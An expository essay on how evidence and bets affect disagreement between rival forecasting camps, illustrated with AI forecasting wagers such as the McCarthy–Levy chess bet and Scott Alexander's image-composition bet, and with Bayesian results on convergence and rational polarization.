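# Whether evidence makes rival camps agree, and how goalposts move in disputed AI forecasts

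## The question and the terms it needs

People who disagree about the future often name a test in advance, such as an experiment, a date or a score, that each side expects to support its view. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasters have studied what happens after the result is known. Sometimes the two sides move closer together, but often the losing side concedes the narrow point and keeps most of its earlier beliefs. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have produced many such tests, and one of the earliest was a bet on chess.

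In August 1968 John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of AI research, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and the host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Both sides were sure they would win. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that the sum was more than half his yearly salary and that he chose it because he was certain of winning. Michie doubled his own share around 1974, although nobody had written down the terms of the bet.

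Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by three and a half points to one and a half. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had joined the bet later, never paid. McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter saying that he did not mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program, and the strong programs of the day used brute force, searching huge numbers of positions with little intelligence.

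Meanwhile the winner, Levy, told the magazine *Omni* that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer world champion nonsense, but that he now felt sure there would be one. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces the interview. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

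Whether the evidence made the bettors agree has no single answer here. They agreed about who owed money, except perhaps Kozdrowicki. McCarthy saw little in the result that bore on his view of machine intelligence, and Levy moved towards the losers' forecast while collecting their cheques.

### Three outcomes that pass for agreement

A camp is a group of people who share a forecast and usually the reasons for it. For example, one camp might give a claim a 10% chance and another might give it 60%. If a new result moves them to 20% and 70%, the gap between them is still 50 points. This is parallel updating, in which both camps move in the same direction by a similar amount. If they move to 30% and 65% instead, the gap narrows to 35 points, which is convergence. If both move to 65%, the gap closes.

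People use "agreement" for parallel updating, convergence and a closed gap, but only a closed gap is agreement in the ordinary sense. "Both sides updated" accurately describes parallel updating, though people can easily take it to mean that the camps converged. Camps can converge while moving in opposite directions, as when one goes from 10% to 25% and the other from 60% to 50%.

Camps can also move apart. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) cites polls from September 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony to a US Senate committee. The share of the public who did not know whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% days later. Belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45%, and belief in Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%. After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.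 Freeborn and colleagues give no party breakdown from before the hearing, so the figures are better evidence that undecided people took sides than that committed people hardened their views.

### How far a result should move someone

The probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

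posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (not the Gary Marcus who appears below) give a real pair of priors. They bet on revenue thresholds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, and Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. In a hypothetical case, a bad earnings report comes out that both men consider six times more probable if the crash is coming than if it is not. Each man multiplies his odds of a crash by six, then does the same for two more such reports, each independent of the others.

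| | Remmelt | Marcus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 25% (1 to 3) | 4% (1 to 24) | 21 points |
| After one report | 67% (2 to 1) | 20% (1 to 4) | 47 points |
| After two | 92% (12 to 1) | 60% (3 to 2) | 32 points |
| After three | 99% (72 to 1) | 90% (9 to 1) | 9 points |

Remmelt and Marcus agree completely about what each report means, and neither makes a mistake, yet the first report more than doubles the gap between them in percentage points. Measured in odds, the gap stays the same, because Remmelt's odds are eight times Marcus's in every row. A gap that widens after shared evidence therefore doesn't prove bias, and anyone who measures convergence has to choose a scale and state which one they used.

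Everything in the table depends on the shared likelihood ratio. If Marcus thought a bad report was equally likely with or without a crash, his ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 4% no matter how many reports came in.

### Cruxes, tests and rules

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. *Double Crux*, a page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it, the other believes there are none, and either would switch sides if persuaded on that point. Whether the lake has crocodiles is a "double crux" because it is a crux for both of them.

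Two camps can find a crux and still lack a test that would settle it. Watching the lake for an afternoon without seeing a crocodile would barely change the mind of the person who fears them, since crocodiles hide. Draining the lake would be a decisive test, meaning an observation that both camps agree beforehand would settle all or most of their dispute. In terms of Bayes' rule, both camps must expect a likelihood ratio large enough to overwhelm the difference in their priors.

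Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding which outcome counts as yes and which as no. The chess bet had none. McCarthy had said that a program would be able to beat Levy, and Chess 4.7 did beat him in the fourth game of a match that Levy won. A stubborn loser might have argued that one game was enough to win the bet.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is between a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill and one that includes the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it profits on average only if the true chance of winning is above 20%.

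A rule precise enough for anyone to check is nearly always narrower than the dispute behind it. Remmelt and Marcus note that criteria for a market crash are hard to write because so many candidate measures can move for unrelated reasons. Marcus thought that if he lost, it would most likely be because of something odd, such as fraud at one of the companies.

### Moved goalposts and honest revision

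Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for judging a claim, once the result is known or looks likely, in a way that favours whoever makes the change. People also revise tests for a good reason, when they find that a test doesn't measure what both sides wanted it to. One bet on AI pictures includes an example of each, and a third episode that is hard to classify.

In June 2022, image generators asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick could produce all three but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts betting a commenter called Vitor $100 that this would change within three years. Vitor thought the failure reflected something fundamental that such systems lack, an internal model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, including the one with the fox. Alexander would win if, for at least three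 of the five, one of ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

In the honest revision, the bettors agreed that robots could stand in for humans, because some image models of the time refused to draw people. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later checked the pictures, gives the same reason for using robots with Google's model Imagen. A refusal to draw a farmer reflects company policy and gives no evidence about composition, the subject of the dispute.

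Alexander then moved the goalposts in September 2022, three months into the bet. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Alexander, 2022), he declined to claim that Imagen had fully mastered composition but called it "a significant enough improvement to win the bet". Significant improvement is a looser standard than correctness in every detail, and he adopted it after seeing the pictures. The shift was mild, since he also believed that three of the pictures met the letter of the terms. Readers protested. Surge AI's labellers passed one of the five prompts, objecting that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. He could be held to the original terms because he had written them down, which is the best argument for doing so.

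In June 2025 a newer model got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied at once in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He granted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed the larger inference that AI had mastered building wholes out of parts.

The obvious clues to whether someone has moved a goalpost are timing, consent and advantage, and in Marcus's case they conflict. He objected after the result, and the objection suited him, but he had never accepted the five prompts as a test. Surge AI had already asked how well the bet measured image understanding after a check in January 2024, when Alexander had not yet won and the company expected that he would. Alexander also reports that the winning model failed on a longer prompt. The terms of the bet settled who paid $100, but not what a win would prove about understanding,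 so Marcus broke no rule. McCarthy's letter of 1978 is a similar case, except that McCarthy had made the bet himself, and he does not mention intelligent programs in either of Levy's accounts of the party.

### Why AI forecasts invite these quarrels

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) described the hopeful theory that falsifiable predictions should ultimately lead to "agreement between people of opposite opinions". They then explained why predictions about AI rarely work that way.

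Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, but definitions differ, so two people can forecast the date of AGI and mean different events. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who in 2026 thought the field was 70 to 80% of the way there, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who thought AGI had arrived. Huang meant an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he gave such agents no chance of building another Nvidia.

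Even concrete words leave room for interpretation. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), depended on whether the pictures would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge AI. The community forecast was 90% for yes, but Chen passed the pictures for two of the five prompts, so the question resolved as no.

Forecasts about distant dates make matters worse. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Someone who forecasts that far ahead gets no correction for most of a career. Michie, who hosted the 1968 party, surveyed computer scientists in 1972. More than forty years later, *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) found that almost three quarters of their forecasts had still not been refuted.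 Narrower questions now resolve much sooner, as the picture bet did.

The measures also change quickly, often for good reasons. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI tests, argues that researchers should replace fixed benchmarks with ones they keep renewing, because developers learn to fit any fixed target. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI's model o3 had scored highly on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that o3 was not AGI and that the test was too limited. It proposed a test that would set an AI any kind of goal in any kind of world, and never use the same world twice. That may well be a better test of intelligence, but to a camp that had staked its forecast on ARC-AGI, the change looks like moving the goalposts.

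### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Freeborn and colleagues cite a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It implies that two ideal reasoners will come to agree about future events if they update by Bayes' rule, neither rules out what the other thinks possible, and both see the same endless stream of evidence. Real people have only finite evidence, and the theorem gives no limit on how long agreement takes.

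Experiments can show that a particular argument or fact changed people's minds, because they randomly assign who sees it. But they usually follow people who have little at stake in the answer, and only for a short time. Records of real arguments avoid the artificial setting, but researchers can't control who sees which argument. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and award a badge to whoever succeeds. The badge records only the poster's own yes-or-no judgment, so it misses small shifts, and people on the forum were already willing to hear opposing arguments.

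In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views design and carry out a study together, so the participants care about the question and commit to the test before they see the result. Few people volunteer for one, and those who do may be unusually open to correction. Scored forecasts provide the dated probabilities from before and after an event that are needed to measure convergence, but the numbers alone don't explain why anyone's view changed. A long public dispute between two camps provides many such reasons, but it is a single case.

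Bets add a cost to being wrong and give people a reason to write clear terms, but they reveal less about belief than one might hope, as McCarthy's cheque and letter illustrate. Studies of failed predictions record the explanations forecasters give afterwards, such as that the timing was off or that some outside event intervened. These studies can show how common an excuse is. Some excuses are true, but whether one is true in a given case is a separate question.

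## Why both sides can expect the same test to prove them right

Two people who reason perfectly and agree on exactly how a test works can each expect the result to favour their own side and persuade the other person. So the fact that Levy and McCarthy each expected to win the same chess bet doesn't show that one of them was fooling himself.

### What each side expects

Nobody can expect evidence to move her belief in a known direction. If Anne gives a claim a 90% chance and is sure that tomorrow's report will raise that to 95%, she already has reason to be at 95% today. She can think a small rise is likely, but only if a larger, less likely fall balances it. The average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, must equal her prior.

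The same is not true of her opponent's belief. Suppose Bob gives the claim a 10% chance, and he and Anne run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a negative result has a ratio of 1/9. Anne starts with odds of 9 to 1 and Bob with odds of 1 to 9.

| | Anne | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
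| After a positive result | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After a negative result | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Anne gives a positive result a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She therefore expects her own belief to average 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90 after the test, which is where it started. But she expects Bob's to rise from 0.10 to an average of 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.012, or about 0.41. Bob, using the same method, gives a negative result a probability of 0.82. He expects his own belief to average 0.10 and Anne's to fall from 0.90 to an average of about 0.59.

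So both have reason to welcome the test, and both know that the gap will shrink from 0.80 to about 0.49 whichever result comes. They disagree about who will move more. One of them will get a result that he or she thought only 18% likely and will move by 40 points, while the winner moves by 9.

However, the loser stops at 50%. An opponent who goes from 10% to 50% has updated exactly as much as Bayes' rule requires, though a winner who hoped for a convert may find this stubborn.

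Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that such expectations are subjective and that only one of the two people can be correct. If the claim is true, the test comes out positive nine times in ten, and averaged over many such tests, Bob would end at 0.45 and Anne at 0.94. If it is false, they would average 0.06 and 0.55. In both cases, the two beliefs move on average in the same direction, towards the truth.

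### The theorem and its conditions

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a general version of this. Their Anne and Bob hold different priors about some quantity, such as the quality of a product. Each knows the other's prior, and they agree on how probable every test result is at every value of the quantity. Let Anne's prior average be the lower of the two. Then:

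Anne's prior average ≤ what she expects Bob's average to be after a better test ≤ what she expects it to be after a weaker test ≤ Bob's prior average

Bob likewise expects the test to move Anne closer to his own position, though not past it. Each expects a more informative test to move the other more.

"More informative" has an exact meaning here, which comes from David Blackwell. One test is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results would reproduce the results of the other. For example, someone who took Anne and Bob's 90% test and reversed three results in every eight at random would have a test that is right 60% of the time. With the priors still at 0.90 and 0.10, the accuracy of the test makes a large difference:

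| How often the test is right | Anne expects Bob to be at | Bob expects Anne to be at | Gap after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column illustrates a corollary of the theorem, which is that both people expect a more informative test to reduce the distance between their averages by more. With a perfect test, both are certain that no disagreement will remain, but Anne expects them to finish near her end of the scale and Bob expects them to finish near his. Two camps can therefore sincerely agree that a test will settle their dispute while disagreeing about which side it will favor. Using a convenient proxy instead may leave most of the dispute unresolved, since the middle rows show that a test that is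 right three times in four barely reduces a disagreement of this size.

The theorem always applies to a claim that is either true or false. When there are more than two possibilities, it requires two conditions. Higher test results must consistently point to higher values of the quantity, and the ratio of Bob's prior probability to Anne's must never fall as the value increases.

Two people's priors can easily differ in shape even when their averages are close. Suppose the effect of a new technology will be small (0), medium (1) or large (2). Anne thinks it will probably be small or large, and gives the three outcomes 50%, 10% and 40%. Bob expects a medium effect and gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Their averages are 0.9 and 1.0. A study then reveals only whether the effect is large. If it is, they agree completely. If it isn't, Anne's average drops to 0.17 and Bob's only to 0.89.

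Anne gives that second outcome a 60% chance and Bob gives it 90%. So before the study, Anne expects the gap between their averages to grow from 0.1 to 0.43, and Bob expects it to grow to 0.65. Anne even expects Bob's average to rise, away from hers. Kartik and colleagues give a general method for constructing such cases. Anne and Bob disagreed about nearly everything from the start, but this was hard to see because their averages were similar. Two camps could be in the same position if one expects AI either to stall or to advance explosively and the other expects steady progress.

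### Waiting for vindication

Someone who expects the next result to persuade her opponent has a reason to delay a compromise. Kartik and colleagues find parts of this reasoning in several earlier models of people with different priors, including Yildiz (2004), Che and Kartik (2009) and Hirsch (2016).

Suppose Anne and Bob have to divide £100. Anne's share in pounds will be the average of their two probabilities in per cent, and Bob will get the rest. If they settle now, they get £50 each. If they wait for the 90% test, Anne expects the average to rise to about 66, because she expects Bob's probability to rise to 41 and her own to average 90. Bob expects the average to fall to about 34, which would leave him £66, so together they expect about £131 from the £100.

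Each would therefore pay up to £15 for the test, or accept a delay that cost as much. When the result arrives, one gains about £24, the other loses the same amount, and both have paid for the wait. For a test that is right 99% of the time, each would pay up to £35. Neither is being stubborn or irrational. If each thought no test could persuade the other, they would have no reason to wait and could settle at once.

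People also pay for tests they expect to go against them. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, a seller has private information about her product's quality and can pay for a public test before buyers decide what the product is worth. Sellers above a certain quality take the test, and buyers know this, so even before seeing the result they think well of anyone who takes it. The seller at the cutoff knows she is the weakest of those who take it and expects the result to lower buyers' opinion of her, but she pays because refusing would look worse.

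A more accurate test would lower their opinion of her further, so fewer sellers pay for one. Kartik and colleagues conclude that a company with a monopoly on testing can earn the most by selling a test that reveals nothing. So willingness to take a test is weak evidence of confidence in the result, at least when refusing would be embarrassing.

### When one result widens the gap

The theorem is about the average over possible results, so a single result can still push people apart. In an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, described in a later section, the worried camp put the probability of the feared outcome at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose they see a result that both consider ten times as likely if that outcome is coming than if it is not. The worried camp's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%, while the sceptics' probability rises to about 1.2%. The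 gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, much as it grew for Remmelt and Marcus after one hypothetical earnings report.

An equally strong result in the other direction would lower the worried camp's estimate to about 2.4% and the sceptics' to about 0.01%, nearly ending the dispute. If the test is equally reliable both ways, the worried camp expects the sceptics' estimate to rise, on average, only from 0.12% to about 0.31%, while the sceptics expect the worried camp's to fall from 20% to about 9%. Both camps still expect the gap to narrow, as the theorem requires, but the worried camp expects it to narrow by only a fifth of a percentage point and sees a 25% chance of the result that would more than triple it. For that camp, the test is a poor way to win the argument, however informative it may be about the risk itself.

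The result does not change the gap between the camps when it is measured as a ratio of odds, and the same was true of Remmelt and Marcus. The worried camp's odds are about 208 times the sceptics' both before and after. In log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, each camp adds the same number, so the distance between them stays the same. Kartik and colleagues measure disagreement by the difference in averages, which they admit is coarse, and their corollary does not apply to log-odds.

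Percentages are more useful for deciding how much to spend on a precaution, and log-odds for working out how much more evidence a sceptic needs. Here the sceptics' odds are always between 100 and 1,000 times lower than the worried camp's, so they need between two and three more results, each multiplying their odds by ten, to reach the worried camp's current position. If results of this strength keep favouring the worried camp, the gap between the camps peaks at 85 percentage points after the second result, then falls to 45 after the third, 8 after the fourth and less than one after the fifth.

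### Agreement in the long run

The best-known guarantee that such gaps eventually close is Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of evidence. Their starting probabilities may differ enormously, as long as neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. As observations accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, except on a set of streams to which both gave zero probability.

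Evidence may never bring two people to agree if one of them gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, gives the example of two people watching coin flips, one certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. No number of flips will change either person's mind. In a milder case, one person considers every bias possible and the other rules out only a coin that favours heads. They come to agree if the coin favours tails, but they end in total disagreement if it favours heads, because the second person gave the truth zero probability and no evidence can raise that.

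*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) replaces the condition with a betting game. A gambler bets against both forecasters at the odds each announces. Vovk proved that the gambler has a strategy guaranteeing that either the forecasts converge or the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

Suppose Anne gives an event a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.1, and the gambler starts with £1 to bet against each of them. The gambler follows Vovk's formula and places bets that are fair by each forecaster's own odds. If the event happens, the £1 bet against Bob becomes £5 and the £1 bet against Anne shrinks to 56p. If it doesn't happen, the amounts are reversed. In both cases, the product of the two sums rises by a factor of 2.8. If Anne and Bob keep disagreeing this much and keep taking bets, the product grows without limit, so at least one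 of the sums must become enormous, and the forecaster on the other side of those bets loses that money.

Like the original, Vovk's theorem doesn't give the speed of agreement, and he calls it "merely asymptotic; it is not quantitative". QuantEcon simulated how quickly two people come to agree when one starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, and neither rules out any bias. Across 80 simulated coins, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the person who had expected heads 89% of the time needed a very long run of flips to consider such a strong bias plausible.

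By the 500th flip, the same two people's forecasts for the next flip differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Their remaining disagreement is about the distant future, such as the exact share of heads in the long run. Camps that argue about AI could likewise expect similar results next year but disagree widely about where those results lead. They also have less evidence than the two people do, and it is much less tidy than coin flips.

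### Agreement through conversation

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who receive the same information. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann considered the opposite case, where people share a prior but have since learned different things. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

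Announcing a probability once is often not enough to reach agreement, as Liang illustrates with a guessing game. Someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and two players estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Carly learns only whether the number is in 1 to 4, in 5 to 8, or is 9. Her partner learns only whether it is in 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9. The number is 1, so Carly announces 1/2 and her partner 1/3. Both then repeat their figures and appear deadlocked.

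Carly can still learn from her partner repeating his answer. If his range had been 4 to 6, he would have worked out from her first announcement that the number was 4 and raised his probability to 1. Since he didn't, his range must be 1 to 3, so Carly moves to 1/3 as well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanging probabilities like this always ends in agreement when the number of possibilities is finite. But the answer people agree on isn't always the best one. In another of Liang's examples, both players say 1/2 and stop there, although pooling their information would have made them certain.

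Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* disproves his initial conjecture that honest people still disagree because such a conversation would take absurdly long. Two people who want their estimates to end up within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. To get within 0.1 with 90% probability, that is 1,000 messages times some constant, and halving the distance quadruples the number. Working out what to say is harder. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power also doesn't depend on how much they know, but he calls it "still not practical" because the work grows exponentially as ε and δ shrink.

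Aaronson also shows how strange a conversation between people with a common prior would look. Two friends discuss whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice says 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move him to 10 or 15%. If they had a common prior, she should expect her reply to bring him to 90% on average, because he would treat her opinion as a summary of evidence he hasn't seen.

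Even with a test, Anne expected to bring Bob only to 0.41. Their priors differ, and nothing in the example makes her opinion evidence for him. Aaronson argues that his result leads back to the question of where different priors come from. Any cause one might name, such as a career or a kindergarten teacher, is an experience that two people with the same starting point could have updated on. Following Cowen and Hanson, he traces the difference as far back as genes, and asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

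## Why shared evidence can leave a disagreement standing

Anne and Bob could count on their test to narrow the gap between them because they agreed about how reliable it was. People in real disputes often disagree about how reliable the evidence is, or are unsure. Some of their disagreements can then persist no matter how much evidence they share, even if nobody reasons badly.

### Doubts about what the evidence means

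Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a tiny doubt about what the evidence means can keep two people disagreeing forever. This is possible because people learn about a question and about the meaning of the evidence at the same time. In the paper's example, a university president is deciding on a promotion, and the head of the department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. She would be impressed if the candidate had three papers in it and more impressed by five, but 2,000 would make her begin to doubt the description of the journal.

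In their main example, given here with illustrative numbers, Anne and Bob read an endless series of reports, each favourable or unfavourable to a claim. Anne gives the claim a probability of 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3. Anne expects 70% of the reports to be favourable if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, give or take a percentage point. Bob expects 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the reports are unrelated to the claim, in which case any share of favourable reports is equally likely.

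| Favourable reports in the long run | Anne | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None read yet | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Bob is 99% sure that the share will settle near 75% or 25% and that he will then know whether the claim is true. He also knows that Anne will take either figure as a sign that the reports are worthless and keep her original opinion. Anne is likewise almost certain that she will learn the truth and that Bob will dismiss the reports and keep his original opinion.

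Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for any set of expectations, certain doubts can leave Anne and Bob both expecting to end up far apart, even as those doubts shrink towards zero. This is compatible with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because the two come to agree about how many future reports will be favourable and disagree only about what the reports show.

The cutoff in the example is suspiciously sharp, since a share of 71% convinces Anne and a share of 72% doesn't change her mind at all. If expectations taper off gradually instead, whether disagreement lasts depends on how fast they do so. With thin tails, such as those of the normal distribution, disagreement disappears as people's doubts shrink to zero. Some disagreement remains if the tails are fat, as in the Pareto distribution, and people who are unsure of their own model tend to have expectations with fat tails.

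In this smoother version, small doubts matter mainly when people also differ widely about what the evidence should look like. Suppose two people both start at 50%, with Pareto tails that fall off as the square of the distance. If one expects a true claim to produce 60% favourable reports and the other expects 90%, they should expect to finish about 26 percentage points apart. If they expect 70% and 75%, the expected gap is about one point.

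Acemoglu and colleagues also show that beliefs can come together and stay close for a long time before they separate. All of this concerns claims that nobody observes directly, so the problem ends for a dated forecast once the outcome is known. No outcome on a set date will show whether an image generator understands what it draws, which helps explain why Alexander's bet settled so little for Gary Marcus.

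### When careful reasoners move apart

Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses this example to introduce a general condition for people who have different priors but agree about how everything in a situation works. If every unknown affects the evidence only through the disputed claim, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If another unknown, such as who is playing white, affects the evidence separately, their beliefs can move in opposite directions, either towards each other or apart.

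Jern and colleagues modeled a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both grew more confident in their views. In one of their models, a supporter gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts think it doesn't. An opponent holds the reverse of both views. Both agree that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the expert consensus is right, but only half the time if the consensus is wrong, because researchers' bias then works against the facts.

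Two conflicting studies are therefore a sign that the consensus is wrong. The supporter infers that experts have underrated the death penalty and rises to 88%, while the opponent infers that they have overrated it and falls to 12%.

These two readers disagree partly about what experts think, which a survey could settle. If both learned that most experts think the death penalty works, the same two studies would lower the supporter's confidence that it does to 59% and the opponent's to 8%, and the gap would shrink from 60 points to 51. Someone who sees an opponent's view move the "wrong" way should look for an unstated assumption like this before alleging bias.

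Jern and colleagues generated models with random probabilities to find out whether such cases are flukes. Between 4.8% and 11.7% of the models produced divergence, depending on their type. The researchers claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule out that its participants reasoned this way. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) fits similar models to experimental data on beliefs about climate change.

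People can also move apart on two questions at once. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) gives an example in which one person leans liberal on economic and immigration policy and the other leans conservative on both. Each gives a probability of 5/8 that his own side has the better policy on each issue. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. Each person's probability for his own side rises to 3/4 on both issues, so the gap between them on each issue doubles from 25 percentage points to 50.

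One camp might think AI progress will probably be fast and dangerous, while another thinks it will probably be slow and safe. Proof that fast progress would be dangerous and slow progress would be safe would make both camps more confident without favouring either.

However, the two move in the same direction on whole packages of policies. The probability that conservative policies are best on *both* issues doubles for each of them, from 1/8 to 1/4 for the liberal and from 3/8 to 3/4 for the conservative. Danenberg proves that stronger kinds of divergence, which take combinations of issues into account, are either temporary or impossible for people who follow Bayes' rule. Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, so they can easily miss the difference between these kinds of divergence.

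### Mistrust between camps

People also judge evidence by who reports it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, built a computer model of a group whose members all want the truth and share honest data. Each member faces two unrelated problems, such as choosing between two pills for each of two illnesses. For each illness, everyone knows that one pill works half the time. The other is slightly better, but members don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they use whichever pill they think is better and update their beliefs on the results that everyone reports.

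When members trust all reports equally, the group always reaches a consensus, though sometimes a false one. Weatherall and O'Connor then made trust depend on agreement. A member's confidence that a reported result really happened is:

1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if that is negative

Here d is the distance between her beliefs and the reporter's, m is the strength of mistrust, and p is the probability she gave the result beforehand. Suppose m is 2 and p is 75%. If d is 0.2, she is 90% confident in the report and learns from it. If d is 0.5, her confidence is 75%, the same as before, so she learns nothing. If d is 0.8, her confidence drops to 60%, and she moves away from whatever the report supports. In a second version of the model, members ignore reports from people that far away, and the group still splits.

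The distance is measured across both problems together, so a member who disagrees with a colleague about one illness also discounts that colleague's results on the other. As mistrust rises, the group divides into camps that share opinions on both problems, even though the problems are unrelated. False beliefs become more common, because a member who prefers the worse pill never tests the better one and discounts the people who do. Very mild mistrust did no such harm, and in one version it slightly raised the share of true beliefs, probably because slower learning kept the group from settling too early.

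Weatherall and O'Connor call the rule defensible because someone who keeps reaching conclusions you think are false does look unreliable. Their model contains no liars, and they note that mistrust can protect a group that includes liars. A different rule might reverse the result. If members judged each other by the topic they agreed on most, discussing more topics could increase their influence on one another.

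Under Bayes' rule, a camp can't expect evidence to make it more confident on average, and none of these models changes that. Yet *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* observes that people can often predict how their opinions will develop based on the social and professional circles they belong to. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that neither background beliefs nor patterns of trust can make predictable polarization rational under standard Bayesian assumptions. He rejects those assumptions and thinks predictable polarization can still be rational.

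### Which assumption takes the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). A theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong but not which part. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body". According to Gershman (2019), the Duhem–Quine thesis holds that nobody can determine which part is to blame. Ariew (1984, *The Duhem Thesis*) distinguishes this joint thesis from Duhem's own.

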